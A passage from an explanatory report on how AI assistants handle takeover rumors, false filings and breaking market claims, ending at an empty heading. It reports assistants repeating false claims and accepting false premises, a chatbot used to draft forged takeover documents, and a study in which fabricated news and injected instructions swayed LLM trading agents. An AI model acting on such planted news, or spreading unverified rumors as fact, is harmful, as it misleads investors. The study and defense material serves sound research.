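- Between the rumor and the denial, these stocks had an average abnormal move of 4.5% a day.
- On the day of the denial the average was 3.6%, and on the next day 2.8%.
- The moves took about 26 days to return to normal, compared with about three days for other kinds of rumor.

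Faster clarifications did not calm prices significantly more than slower ones. The study had no comparison group of companies that stayed silent, so it cannot show how much the announcements calmed prices. Prices might have settled anyway as traders lost interest.

In this sample, large price swings were normal for weeks after a company denied good news. An assistant should therefore treat them as poor evidence that a denial is false, even if they make it look as if traders know something.

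### What each response supports

The table lists the possible responses to a takeover rumor, roughly from the most informative to the least. A trading halt comes last because its meaning depends on the reason for it.

| Response | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The facts that the company states | Whether a deal will follow, and any details the company did not mention |
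| Specific denial, such as "we are not in talks with anyone and have received no offer" | The rumor was very probably false when the company answered | Talks that begin later, and the small chance of a lie |
| Narrow or vague denial, such as "the report is inaccurate" | At least one detail is probably wrong | Whatever the wording does not cover |
| "We do not comment on speculation" | Usually nothing, unless the company normally denies false rumors | Almost everything |
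| Silence | Nothing at first, and later some evidence against the rumor where the rules require an answer | Almost everything |
| Trading halt | News may be coming, or the price moved too fast | Whether the news concerns the rumor, and whether it is good or bad |

Confirmed talks can still collapse, so even a confirmation does not settle whether a bid will follow, which is what most users care about. Applying Ahern and Sosyura's odds multiplier for a confirmed rumor, 3.43, to a starting estimate of one third gives only about a 63% chance of a bid.

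Narrow denials are the easiest official disclosures to misread. In the *Greenfield* case, the drinks company Heublein was negotiating with the tobacco company Reynolds when its shares began trading unusually heavily. The NYSE asked for a statement, and Heublein answered that it knew of no reason for the activity. The majority conceded that Heublein knew of information that could have explained the trading, but did not find the statement misleading, reasoning that Heublein did not know that anyone had leaked the talks. The judge who wrote separately thought Heublein had breached its duty not to mislead.

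Four years later, in *Basic*, the Supreme Court preferred the stricter reading of a similar statement. It took "no corporate developments" to mean that management knew of no events that would explain the trading, whether or not there had been a leak. That makes such a statement riskier for a company in talks, but the company still has many ways to word a statement carefully. If a newspaper reports an offer of $50 a share and the real offer is $48, the company can truthfully call the report inaccurate. An assistant should tell the user which part of the claim the company addressed, rather than summarize the statement as "the company denied the rumor."

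Trading halts have several causes, two of which Hamilton & Associates' *NYSE Amends Rules For The Release of Material News* describes. Before the market opens, the NYSE can halt a stock if the company says it is about to announce material news and asks for the halt. During trading hours, it can halt a stock when it needs information from the company, for instance about material news or whether the company still meets the listing requirements. US exchanges also pause a stock automatically, usually for five minutes, when its price moves too far too quickly. This requires no news, so a rumor alone can set off a pause.

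Exchanges publish a reason with each halt. On Nasdaq, for example, the code T1 means that news is pending, T12 means that the exchange has asked the company for information, and LUDP marks an automatic volatility pause. Looking up the code takes seconds and often corrects a user who assumes that a halt means a deal is coming.

### False statements in official channels

Occasionally, a statement attributed to a company did not come from it, or the company does not exist.

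On May 14, 2015, a firm calling itself PTG Capital Partners used EDGAR, the SEC's public database of filings, to file a tender offer (a public offer to buy shares directly from their owners) for the cosmetics company Avon. It offered $18.75 a share, which Courthouse News reports was 181% of the previous day's close. According to Fox Business' *SEC Sues Over Alleged Hoax Avon Buyout Bid*, the offer looked plausible at first because Avon was already the subject of takeover speculation and the bidder's name resembled that of TPG Capital, a real private equity firm.

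Avon's shares rose 20% on the filing, even though traders were skeptical of it. The offer was at least 81% above the market price, so by the formula for implied probability, a 20% rise means traders gave the bid no more than about a one in four chance.

The SEC (2015) traced the filing to Bulgaria and accused a trader there, Nedko Nedev, of selling almost half of his account's Avon derivatives at the inflated price. His excess profit was about $5,000. The agency linked the same group to a false EDGAR filing about Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory in 2012 and a false press release about the insurer Tower Group in 2014. Two trading companies settled for civil penalties of $1 million without admitting the allegations. Nedev lost by default and received a civil penalty of $470,000. The SEC (2020) dropped its claims against PTG because it was fictitious.

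SEC staff do not check that an offer is real before it appears on EDGAR, the agency's filing system. Since September 2025 the agency has required everyone who files to log in with individual credentials and multifactor authentication. This should make impostors easier to keep out and to trace, but a filing still shows only that somebody with access submitted it. In the Avon case, the bidder named in the filing was unknown, and a reader who checked whether Avon had confirmed the offer would have had good reason to wait.

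In the second case, an intruder used the SEC's own account on X at 4:11 p.m. New York time on January 9, 2024, to announce that the agency had approved spot bitcoin exchange-traded funds, which hold bitcoin and trade like stocks. About two minutes later, the intruder posted "$BTC," then deleted that post but left the first one up, according to the SEC (2024).

The Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account* explains how the group got in. Eric Council Jr. printed a fake ID, went to an AT&T store in Huntsville, Alabama, and obtained a SIM card linked to the phone number behind the account. He put it in a new iPhone, received the password reset codes and passed them to his co-conspirators. Multifactor authentication might have stopped them, but X had disabled it in July 2023 at the request of SEC staff, who were having trouble logging in. The SEC (2024) acknowledged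 that it stayed off until after the attack. Council later received a 14-month prison sentence.

Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 after the false post and fell by more than $2,000 after the correction. SC Media reported that SEC staff made the correction through the X account of the agency's chair, Gary Gensler. This was sensible because, according to SecurityWeek, the intruder lost access to the SEC's main account sometime between 4:40 and 5:30 p.m. For at least 29 minutes after the false post, readers could not have relied on any further message from that account, including a retraction.

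The next day the SEC did approve 11 such funds. Traders had expected a decision that week, which made the false post believable. Like the White House's denial of a tariff pause in April 2025, the correction accurately described what had happened so far but did not cover what would happen next. The best answer to a user on the evening of January 9 would have been that the SEC had not approved the funds and that a decision was expected very soon.

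### How much to defer, and what to check

An assistant should rely heavily on an authentic, specific statement from a company or regulator. False ones seem to be rare, although nobody appears to have counted them, and the people who make them risk prison or large penalties. Such a statement should outweigh any number of anonymous posts and articles that cite one another. But the assistant should rely on it only for the claims it contains, as of the time it was made.

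A second check is most valuable when a statement is surprising, moves the price sharply and appears in only one place. Those are the conditions under which a forgery pays. Which check is useful depends on what might have gone wrong:

- **Someone may have hijacked the channel.** The assistant should look for the same statement in another channel that the same body controls. The SEC approves funds by written order, so on January 9, 2024 an assistant could have looked for an order on the agency's website. It would have found none.
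- **The party making the statement may be fake.** The assistant should look for confirmation from the other side of the supposed deal, such as Avon in 2015.
- **A real company may be misleading the public.** More statements from the same company add little, as Basic's three denials show. A filing by the bidder, or a statement from a regulator or exchange with its own information, is worth much more.

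A news article about the false Avon filing would have counted as a second check only if the reporter had contacted Avon or found out who was behind PTG.

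## How do false reports spread, and where does an assistant fit in?

Some false reports come from people who have already bought a stock and need its price to rise. Others start as mistakes and can move a price just as far. The harm depends largely on how many people hear the claim before someone traces it to its source. An assistant can help trace the claim, but it can also spread it to more people.

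### How traders profit from false reports

In a "pump and dump," someone might buy 10,000 shares at $2 each, spread a false story about a takeover, and sell at $3. They make $10,000, and the people who bought at $3 lose money when the story proves false. In the version the U.S. Department of Justice describes, the manipulators first gain control of a company's stock, then raise its price with false information or with trades that create fake demand. Small companies whose shares rarely trade are the usual targets, because a few buyers can move the price a lot.

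With bad news, the manipulator sells first. They borrow 10,000 shares, sell them at $3 (a short sale), spread a damaging story, buy the shares back at $2 and return them. False bad news can move a large company's share price too, as happened to the French construction group Vinci in 2016 after somebody forged a press release.

Short selling is legal, and so is publishing criticism of a company, but people disagree about where manipulation begins. When prosecutors won a fraud conviction against the short seller Andrew Left, the Yale accounting professor Frank Zhang objected that it set "a dangerous precedent" for people who publish negative research and then close their trades quickly, according to InvestmentNews' *Andrew Left found guilty of securities fraud scheme*. An assistant should therefore tell the user if a critical report comes from someone who profits when the stock falls, but should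 not treat that as proof that the report is false.

### Van Bommel's model

A person can profit from spreading rumors without lying. Van Bommel (2003), in *Rumors*, modeled a trader who learns something true about a company but has too little money to earn much from it. She buys as many shares as she can, then tells an audience that there is good news, but not how good. The audience buys, and sometimes pushes the price above what the news is worth. Because she knows the news, she can tell when this has happened and sell at the inflated price.

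Gelsomini (2024), in *On the Profitability of Rumors*, a working paper that derives the model again, cites the example Van Bommel used. A stock's true value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 2 below today's price to 2 above it (in dollars, say). People who hear only that the news is good know that the true value is up to $2 above today's price. The average is $1, so their buying raises the price by $1. Two cases show what the trader gains, ignoring trading costs:

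| True value above today's price | What she does after the $1 rise | Profit for each share she could afford | Profit without the rumor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | Sells her share and sells another short | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| $1.60 | Keeps her share | $1.60 | $1.60 |

In the first case she makes $1 on the share she bought and $0.60 on the one she sold short. The rumor quadruples her profit, even though everything she told people was true. In this example the price overshoots for half of all good-news rumors.

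Listening to her is still rational. Followers who act early pay less than $1 above the old price for shares that are worth $1 above it on average, so they lose on some tips but gain overall. Their profit comes from people who trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, and sell too cheaply because they have not heard the rumor.

Listeners can have some reason to trust a rumor even when they do not know who started it, because people who start rumors often have a motive to tell the truth. In a later model that HEC Paris describes, an investor has information that the market would normally take a long time to recognize, but she wants to sell soon. If she shares it truthfully, the price will reflect it before she sells.

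Uninformed people start rumors too, and the audience cannot distinguish them from the informed trader. Let *q* be the probability that an informed trader is active, and *r* the probability that an uninformed person spreads a rumor when she is not. If the two never speak at the same time, the probability that a given rumor comes from the informed trader is *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*). With *q* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, this probability is one third, so a rational audience raises the price by 33 cents instead of $1.

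Gelsomini uses this dilution to dispute Van Bommel's conclusion that spreading rumors is always profitable. A trader who exploits an overshoot pays trading costs on three shares, because she buys one and later sells two, and she earns at most twice the price rise. The rumor is therefore unprofitable if the cost per share is at least two thirds of the rise, which is 22 cents for a 33-cent rise. Gelsomini offers the proofs only on request, but this limit follows from simple arithmetic. It suggests that large numbers of baseless posts make honest but vague tips less profitable, provided that the audience discounts them. An assistant that repeated every rumor with the same confidence would weaken that discount.

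The model fits takeover rumors less well. Gelsomini shows that the scheme also fails when a stock's possible values lie far apart with nothing in between. A takeover is roughly like that, because either a bid comes at, say, 30% above the current price or no bid comes. A rational audience would not pay more than the bid is worth, so a trader who knows that a bid is coming cannot spread the rumor and sell above that value. Someone who spreads a takeover rumor and sells immediately probably doubts that there will be a bid, unless she cannot wait for it, like the investor in the HEC Paris model.

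The user has typically noticed the stock only after it moved. In the model, followers profit by trading before the price has fully adjusted, while somebody who buys later pays what the rumor is worth on average and gains nothing. An assistant usually cannot see who is selling, but it can explain this to the user without knowing whether the rumor is true.

### The fake bid for Touchstone Exploration

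A recent British case involved both an invented takeover and an AI assistant. Between May and November 2024, Christopher Woolcott bought almost £70,000 of shares in Touchstone Exploration, a Canadian oil and gas company listed in London and Toronto, in his own name and those of his wife and son. His lawyer said he had lost money on the shares and wanted to recover it.

A Touchstone shareholder invented a private equity firm and people to represent it, and sent the company a £154 million cash offer with forged supporting documents. The offer was about twice the company's market value. If the news had come out, his shares could have doubled in value, gaining him around £70,000.

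Most of these details come from Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026), which reports what the court heard. The prosecutor said Woolcott had admitted "using ChatGPT for document templates and guidance." Colliander's Swedish report, *Lät ChatGPT fejka miljardbud* (2026; roughly, "Had ChatGPT fake a billion-kronor bid"), gives the assistant a larger role than that admission supports. Woolcott invented the bidder, signed the documents and played the parts himself.

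Touchstone's executives doubted the documents, in which they noticed inconsistencies, and the chief executive, Paul Baay, thought a cash offer at almost double the share price was "too good to be true." He still agreed to a meeting at a London hotel, where Woolcott used a second false name and a Boston accent. Woolcott pressed for the board to announce the bid. He had also joined an online discussion group for Touchstone investors, where he intended to leak the news.

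The fake takeover bid was never announced, so the market could not react to it. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator, states in *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences relating to fake takeover approach* that Woolcott stood to benefit from a price rise "had the fake takeover bid been announced to the market." The case is therefore good evidence that a manipulator used an assistant to prepare a fraud, but it does not show that the assistant helped to move a price.

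The FCA opened a criminal investigation in March 2025. Investigators linked three phone numbers used by the fictitious people to a single handset, and a parking payment placed Woolcott's car near the shop where he had mailed the documents. On September 10, 2026, he pleaded guilty to one count of fraud and three of forgery. On November 10, the FCA announced that he had been sentenced that day to two years in prison, suspended for two years. Colliander adds that he must do 200 hours of unpaid work and pay just over £4,600 in costs.

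The planned leak would have posed an unusual problem for an assistant. "Touchstone has received a £154 million takeover offer" would have been literally true, since the company had received one. If the company had confirmed that much, an assistant that only checked whether an offer existed would have found official support for a fraud. The right thing to check was the bidder. (The false Avon filing of 2015 called for the same check, but there the company had received nothing.)

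Woolcott needed Touchstone's board to announce the bid, or investors to believe his leak, but Jonathan Larmore, an American real estate executive, announced his own bid directly to the public. In late 2023 he published a fake tender offer for WeWork, the office-sharing company, to raise the value of his options on its stock, according to *Florida Man Convicted Of $77 Million Tender Offer Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. WeWork was close to bankruptcy. Larmore made no money, as Colliander notes, but he was still sentenced to prison, according to Investment Executive's *Fake tender offer fraudster sentenced to five years in prison*. No skeptical chief executive sees an announcement like his before the public does, so the first to question the bidder may be a reporter, a trader or an assistant.

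It is hard to say how much ChatGPT helped, since people forged takeover documents long before chatbots existed. An assistant would also struggle to recognize a request for an offer letter template as part of a fraud, because people usually have an honest reason for asking. The plausible danger is that assistants make convincing paperwork easier to produce, which would make a polished document weaker evidence that a deal is real.

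### United Airlines, September 8, 2008

In the United Airlines case, nobody seems to have intended any harm. The airline's parent company filed for bankruptcy in December 2002, and the *Chicago Tribune* reported it. Almost six years later, the story was still on the website of the *South Florida Sun-Sentinel*, which Tribune Co. also owned.

The story appeared on the *Sun-Sentinel*'s list of most-viewed articles over the weekend of September 6–7, 2008. Benton Institute's *Internet-fueled Panic Rocks United Stock* gives two conflicting explanations. Tribune said Google's search engine had apparently highlighted the old story, which brought in readers and put it on the list. Google said its crawler, the program that collects pages for the search engine, had picked up the story only because it was already on the list, with the weekend's date instead of the original. In both accounts, an automated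 system treated a burst of attention as a sign that the story was current.

On Monday, someone at a research firm, Income Securities Advisors, searched Google for "united bankruptcy 2008" and found the article, according to Techdirt's *United Airlines Shares Plummet 75% On Misinformation; Blame Game Begins* (2008). The firm then made the decisive mistake of publishing the item on its page on Bloomberg, a financial data service that traders watch all day. The shares fell from about $12 to as low as $3, and 54 million changed hands before Nasdaq halted trading.

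The research firm insisted that the story had carried the date September 8, 2008. According to NPR, a Tribune spokesman answered that its content was clearly about the events of 2002. Both may have been right. The date would have made the story look new, but someone who read the text could have noticed that it was old.

United called the reports completely false. The price recovered most of its loss that day but not all of it:

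- At the lowest point, the shares were down 76%.
- At the close, they were 11.2% below the previous day's close.
- During the next few days, they traded up to 17% below Monday's close, which is about 26% below the last close before the false story.
- On September 15, a week after the story, they finally traded above the price they had held just before it.

These figures come from Liberty Street Economics (2011), the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog. To measure how much of the later weakness the false story had caused, Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The persistent effects of a false news shock*, used a simple asset-pricing model to estimate where the shares would have traded without it. They put a band of two standard deviations around this estimate to allow for the stock's ordinary fluctuations. After three trading sessions, the actual price was still below the band.

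So the false report probably depressed the price for days after anyone could have known it was false. This evidence comes from one company in the turbulent month of September 2008, and a simple model could easily leave out other reasons for the shares to lag. The immediate losses are clear without a model, because anyone who sold near $3 received less than a third of that day's closing price and did not get their shares back when the report was corrected.

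### Four routes through an assistant

An assistant could repeat several of the mistakes that people made in 2008 and in April 2025. The table separates what somebody has recorded from what follows only by inference from the way assistants work. (How often current assistants make errors of this kind is a question for measurement.)

| Route | Status for assistants | Closest recorded case |
|---|---|---|
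| One answer reaches many users at once | Inferred | "Walter Bloomberg" posting the tariff headline to its large following |
| Repetition hides a single origin | Inferred | X accounts, CNBC and Reuters repeating that headline |
| The assistant reads an old page as new | Partly documented: OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's search results can be outdated | United Airlines, 2008 |
| Other sites republish the assistant's text as a source | Partly documented: a news site published AI-written text with an invented quotation | The same article |

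None of these cases shows an assistant's answer moving a share price.

When a stock jumps, thousands of people may ask the same assistant about it within minutes. Their answers come from the same model, with the same instructions and probably similar search results, so a mistake in one answer is likely to appear in many others. People who research a stock separately make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Outsiders also can't see what an assistant has told its users, whereas ForexLive could see people spreading the tariff headline that "Walter Bloomberg" posted and could warn them publicly.

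An assistant's effect may be smaller than its number of users suggests, because it answers only people who ask, and many of them will have seen the rumor already. The company that runs it can also correct all later answers at once, which nobody could do for the dozens of X accounts that repeated the tariff headline. The risk is probably greatest for small companies with thinly traded stock, where a few hundred additional buyers would affect the price.

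Repetition can mislead readers when an assistant lists copies of one report as if they were separate sources. Suppose a takeover rumor starts with a one in three chance of being true, and each independent report is twice as likely to appear if the rumor is true as if it is false. Five independent reports double the odds five times, which raises the probability to 94%. If four of the five merely copied the first, the odds double only once, and the probability is 50%. An answer with five links looks the same in both cases. A manipulator can also create the copies deliberately. Assistants are probably prone to mistaking copies for independent reports because their searches tend to reuse the rumor's own words.

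An assistant could mistake an old page for a new one, much as the researcher did in 2008. Suppose a user asks why an airline's shares are falling, and the search returns a bankruptcy story with a missing or misleading date. The story would seem to explain the fall. Unlike the Google crawler, though, an assistant can read the whole article in seconds and compare the people, prices and events in it with what it knows about the company. A model that had learned about United's 2002 bankruptcy in training would have had a good chance of recognizing the story. This helps only if the assistant makes the comparison, and it does not help with events more recent than the model's training.

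In the last route, someone publishes what an assistant wrote. AML Intelligence (2025), a news service on financial crime, traced a false quotation from Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, to an article on a site called Fincrime Central. The article's writer, a Mr. Kahn, had started from a real document, the FCA's annual work program. He said that he normally wrote a short version of an article and asked AI "to make it longer."

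If an article about a takeover rumor included an invented quotation from the company's chief executive, the quotation would look like official confirmation. A second assistant that found the article could cite it to other users, and some of them might post the answer elsewhere. Each copy would look like a new source. If a user posted only the sentence that describes the rumor, the next reader would not see that the assistant had called it unconfirmed, or when.

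AML Intelligence documented only the first step, an AI-written falsehood on a news site. It is an inference that another assistant would cite it. Fincrime Central removed the quotation and later deleted the whole article, but an archived copy remained online.

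## How well do current assistants handle breaking claims?

Current assistants are good at finding facts that news organizations published the same day, but they are much less reliable when the question contains a false claim. In a Stanford-led test in February 2026, the best model answered 95.6% of questions about same-day news correctly. When the researchers added an error to each question, four leading models scored between 19% and 70%. In other tests from 2025 and 2026, assistants failed to correct false claims in roughly a quarter to a third of their answers.

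An assistant can fail at retrieval, when the page with the right answer never reaches the model, or at judgment, when the model receives the page and still draws the wrong conclusion. On April 7, 2025, an assistant that missed ForexLive's warning about the tariff headline and answered from the X posts alone would have failed at retrieval. One that found the warning and still reported a tariff pause as fact would have failed at judgment, which a better search engine would not have prevented.

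### Same-day questions

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe the Stanford test in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. From February 9 to 22, they collected newly published BBC News stories in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model turned the stories into 150 multiple-choice questions a day about specific details, such as which city would host the next round of peace talks. Six commercial models with web search answered all 2,100 questions.

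Four of the models also took a smaller test with false premises, described below.

| Model | Ordinary questions: correct | False-premise questions: correct | False premises flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

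These scores depend heavily on web search. Without it, accuracy on the English questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Guessing among the five options would have given 20%.

The multiple-choice format also helped the models. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without answer options. Average accuracy was 86.9% with the options and about 71% without them. Users who ask about a stock don't supply five possible answers, so the lower figure is probably closer to the accuracy they would get.

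Search engines index the BBC well, but the BBC restricts AI companies from collecting its pages. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it and had to find the same facts elsewhere. An assistant could have a similar problem with a takeover rumor that began in a subscription newspaper, because it might have access only to pages that repeat the report.

*Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that the five strongest models got about 16% of the Hindi questions wrong, compared with 5–8% in the other languages. The models often answered from an English page on the same subject that gave different details. A user who asks in Hindi about an Indian company might therefore get a less reliable answer. However, the researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have exaggerated the gap.

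### Retrieval or judgment?

Suzgun and colleagues used three language models to sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the assistant had found too little relevant material or none. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a page on the right subject but with different details. For example, one question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave the figure as 7%, but an assistant found an English page that said 10–12% and answered 10%.

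When a model found a correct source, it almost always extracted the correct answer. Only 8.2% of the errors came from a model overriding the evidence it had retrieved, and 1.5% from dropping a qualifier such as "proposed." Dropped qualifiers matter for rumors because a company's share price can be very different when a deal is "in talks" than when it is "agreed." These errors were probably rare in this test because most questions asked for names, places, dates and figures.

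The split between causes is approximate, because all three language models gave the same classification only 54.5% of the time. The assistant's model also writes the search queries and chooses among the results, so it partly caused some of the retrieval failures.

Failed judgment would probably cause a larger share of the errors on stock rumors than it did in the audit. Each audit question had an answer in a published article, so finding the right page was most of the task. In the first minutes of a rumor, most of the pages an assistant can find repeat the claim. Even if the search works perfectly, the model still has to decide whether any of those pages comes from someone who knows if the claim is true.

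Reputable sources do not solve this problem. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford Cyber Policy Center, describes a study in which assistants struggled to check political claims, most of them old, even though nearly 99% of the sources they cited were credible by NewsGuard's ratings. CNBC and Reuters would presumably also have passed a credibility check on the morning of the tariff headline.

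An answer with a long list of links can still be wrong. GPT-5 cited at least one source in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often and ranked third. Suzgun and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between citing sources and accuracy, though six models are too few to rule one out.

### Questions with a false premise

For the second test, the researchers altered one detail in each of 100 English questions. One altered question asked for a percentage "according to the Heritage Foundation," when the BBC had attributed the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. The false headline about Hassett was also a misattribution, and people could easily have repeated the error by asking an assistant why he had announced a pause.

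On unaltered English questions from the same days, the four models scored 88–96%. When the questions contained a false premise, scores ranged from 70% for Grok 4 to 19% for GPT-5, close to the 17% expected from guessing among six options. Each model answered 100 questions, so each score has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. The gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5 is too large to be chance, though the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet could be.

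Noticing a false premise often did not lead to a correct answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78 of the 100 false premises but answered only 46 questions correctly, so it chose a wrong option at least 32 times after flagging the premise. Grok 4 answered at least 11 questions correctly without flagging the false premise.

The scoring makes these results hard to interpret. The sixth option was "Insufficient information to answer," and Suzgun and colleagues equate accuracy with abstaining, so a model apparently had to choose that option to be right. But the best reply to the question about the Heritage Foundation would be that the figure is 53% and comes from someone else. The multiple-choice format didn't allow that reply, and a model that worked it out and chose 53% would have lost the point. Suzgun and colleagues also attribute Grok 4's lead to a search that often found the correct facts, which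 fits poorly with a test that gives points for abstaining.

The share of false premises flagged, which ranged from 36% to 80%, is therefore probably the better guide for a conversational assistant. Even this may overstate what users would learn, because the researchers counted flags that appeared in the model's reasoning, which a user may never read.

### Fewer refusals, more repeated falsehoods

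NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has tested assistants on false claims since 2024. It has some commercial interest in the results, because AI developers use its data to train and restrict their models. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (NewsGuard, 2025) compares ten assistants in August 2024 and August 2025. The last row of this table is derived from the combined failure rate in NewsGuard (2025).

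| Response to a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated it | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected it | 51% | 65% |

The assistants repeated nearly twice as many false claims as a year earlier but also corrected more of them, because they had stopped refusing to answer. The extra answers do not account for the whole increase in repeated claims, however. Among the questions they answered, the share with a repeated falsehood rose from about 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, possibly because they had previously declined the hardest questions. NewsGuard blames web search, which it says exposed the models to unreliable sites that they could not tell from credible ones. If so, the fault lies in how the models judged sources, since the search returned pages and they relied on the wrong ones.

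The averages combine assistants with very different results. In *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*, Desmarais reports rates of false information from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, with ChatGPT at 40%. But each assistant was tested on only ten false claims, with three prompts for each, so Claude's 10% represents three answers out of 30. One of the three prompts was designed to get around the assistant's safeguards, which few ordinary users would try to do.

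NewsGuard also concluded that the assistants had become more likely to amplify falsehoods during breaking news, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that in a later round, in January 2026, 11 assistants repeated falsehoods just over 28% of the time. Because each round used ten new claims, it is hard to know whether the assistants had improved or the claims were easier.

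The 2024 refusals also failed people asking about a stock, because they left them with only the rumor. Whether the 2025 assistants did better depends on how much worse a confident false answer is than no answer. They did better if it is only slightly worse. But if a refusal counts as one point of harm and a false answer as two, the 2024 assistants come out slightly ahead, with 67 points per 100 questions against 70.

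### Before and after a fact check

A test by Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, comes closer to the conditions of a new rumor. From February 2026, its reporters asked several models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing an article that checked it, then asked again afterward. Before publication, the models could not have found Full Fact's verdict by searching, and often there may have been no other verdict to find.

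Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months, 33 before publication and six after. It does not report how many questions it asked, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. Most of the errors involved models misidentifying pictures or videos. Such errors are more relevant when a user uploads a screenshot of a supposed press release than when the claim is in plain text.

The second round shows that a single reliable page can help. Every model that had wrongly accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window got it right after the fact check appeared. Grok and one Gemini model also corrected other answers by citing Full Fact's articles. But two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, even though another Gemini model and Grok used the fact check to reject it. The published results do not show whether those two models failed to find the article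 or did not believe it.

A correction can also introduce a new mistake. Grok attributed an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact published its article, Grok withdrew the quotation but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor.

OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had tested the models through a developer interface, not the products most people use. Google added that some of the models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it repeated the test. But Google repeated the test only after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact checks were already available. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how the website would handle a rumor that is a few minutes old and has not been fact-checked.

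### Newer models

Most of these results are for models that their developers have since replaced. OpenAI has moved from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2, Anthropic from Claude 4.5 Sonnet to the Claude 5 models, and Google has released successors to Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody appears to have repeated the Stanford false-premise test on the new models, so GPT-5's 19% should not be treated as ChatGPT's current score.

The most recent broad test is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to the then-current versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web search. The questions covered 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December. Each story had a neutral question about whether the event had happened and a second question that assumed it had.

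The assistants corrected the false story about three quarters of the time, and they left it unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the ordinary links, so a user who types a question about a stock into a search engine may get a weaker answer than one who asks an assistant.

Some answers showed the judgment a rumor requires. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. It had looked for the origin of the figure instead of treating its repetition across many pages as confirmation.

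Other answers included the right warning but gave it too late. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR counted an answer as a correction only if the opening, analysis and conclusion were all right, so such answers did not qualify. This standard suits stock rumors well, because a user in a hurry to trade may read only the first lines.

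The test probably still overstates how well assistants handle breaking claims, because NewsGuard had already written fact checks of all 15 stories. According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. That is the usual situation just after a rumor appears.

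### Trading agents and fabricated news

In all of these tests, search results affected the information the models received. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested only the models' judgment, by giving fabricated news directly to trading agents, which are programs in which a language model decides whether to buy, sell or hold a stock.

Their main agent received real market data for one of 15 US stocks, some ordinary news, and one fabricated item. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the agent chose a different action or number of shares than it had without the fabricated item. This happened in 62% of runs. Text that tried to give the agent new instructions, a better-known form of attack, succeeded in only 14%. When the researchers reran the agent without any added text, none of 150 decisions changed, so the changes were not random variation.

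Small changes in presentation had large effects. One fabricated report changed the agent's decision every time, but never did so when the researchers kept the claim and removed either the named source or the signs of urgency. Describing the claim as unconfirmed reduced the success of such reports by 60–80%. The agent seemed to respond more to the style of breaking news than to any evidence, although the drop from 100% to 0% comes from one report about one stock, with five runs per version.

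Stronger models were only partly better. Five of the most effective fabricated news items changed 45% of GPT-5's decisions, about the same as for the older GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every item when the researchers presented it in a block labeled as adversarial, but the same items changed 46% of its decisions when they appeared as ordinary headlines. The 46% figure is the relevant one because false reports don't carry such a label in practice. That figure comes from 12 items that the researchers had chosen because they worked well on the main agent.

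The results on defenses are the most useful part for anyone designing an assistant:

- Judging an item by its text alone is unlikely to work, because a fabricated report and a genuine one can read the same. The check has to use something else, such as where the report came from.
- Three model "analysts" that debated the news before a decision gave almost no protection. The attacks succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 75% for a single agent. The analysts all read the same news, so their agreement added no independent evidence.
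- A separate step that compared the analysts' assessments and passed on a hedged summary cut the rate to 9%. The fabricated claim was still in the material, but the trading model no longer acted on it.
- Adding up to 240 unrelated headlines did not weaken the strongest items. Wang and Saxena did not test genuine reporting that contradicted the false claim, which is what a good search might find.

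These percentages don't measure how often a conversational assistant would mislead a user. The main agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, older model that also came last in the Stanford audit. It could not search for confirmation or reply that the report was unconfirmed, and it had to choose a trade. Instructing it to trade cautiously lowered the success rate in one comparison from 70% to 28%. A changed decision is also not always a bad one, since an investor who reads an alarming report, cannot check it and cancels a planned purchase may be acting sensibly.

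### What nobody has measured

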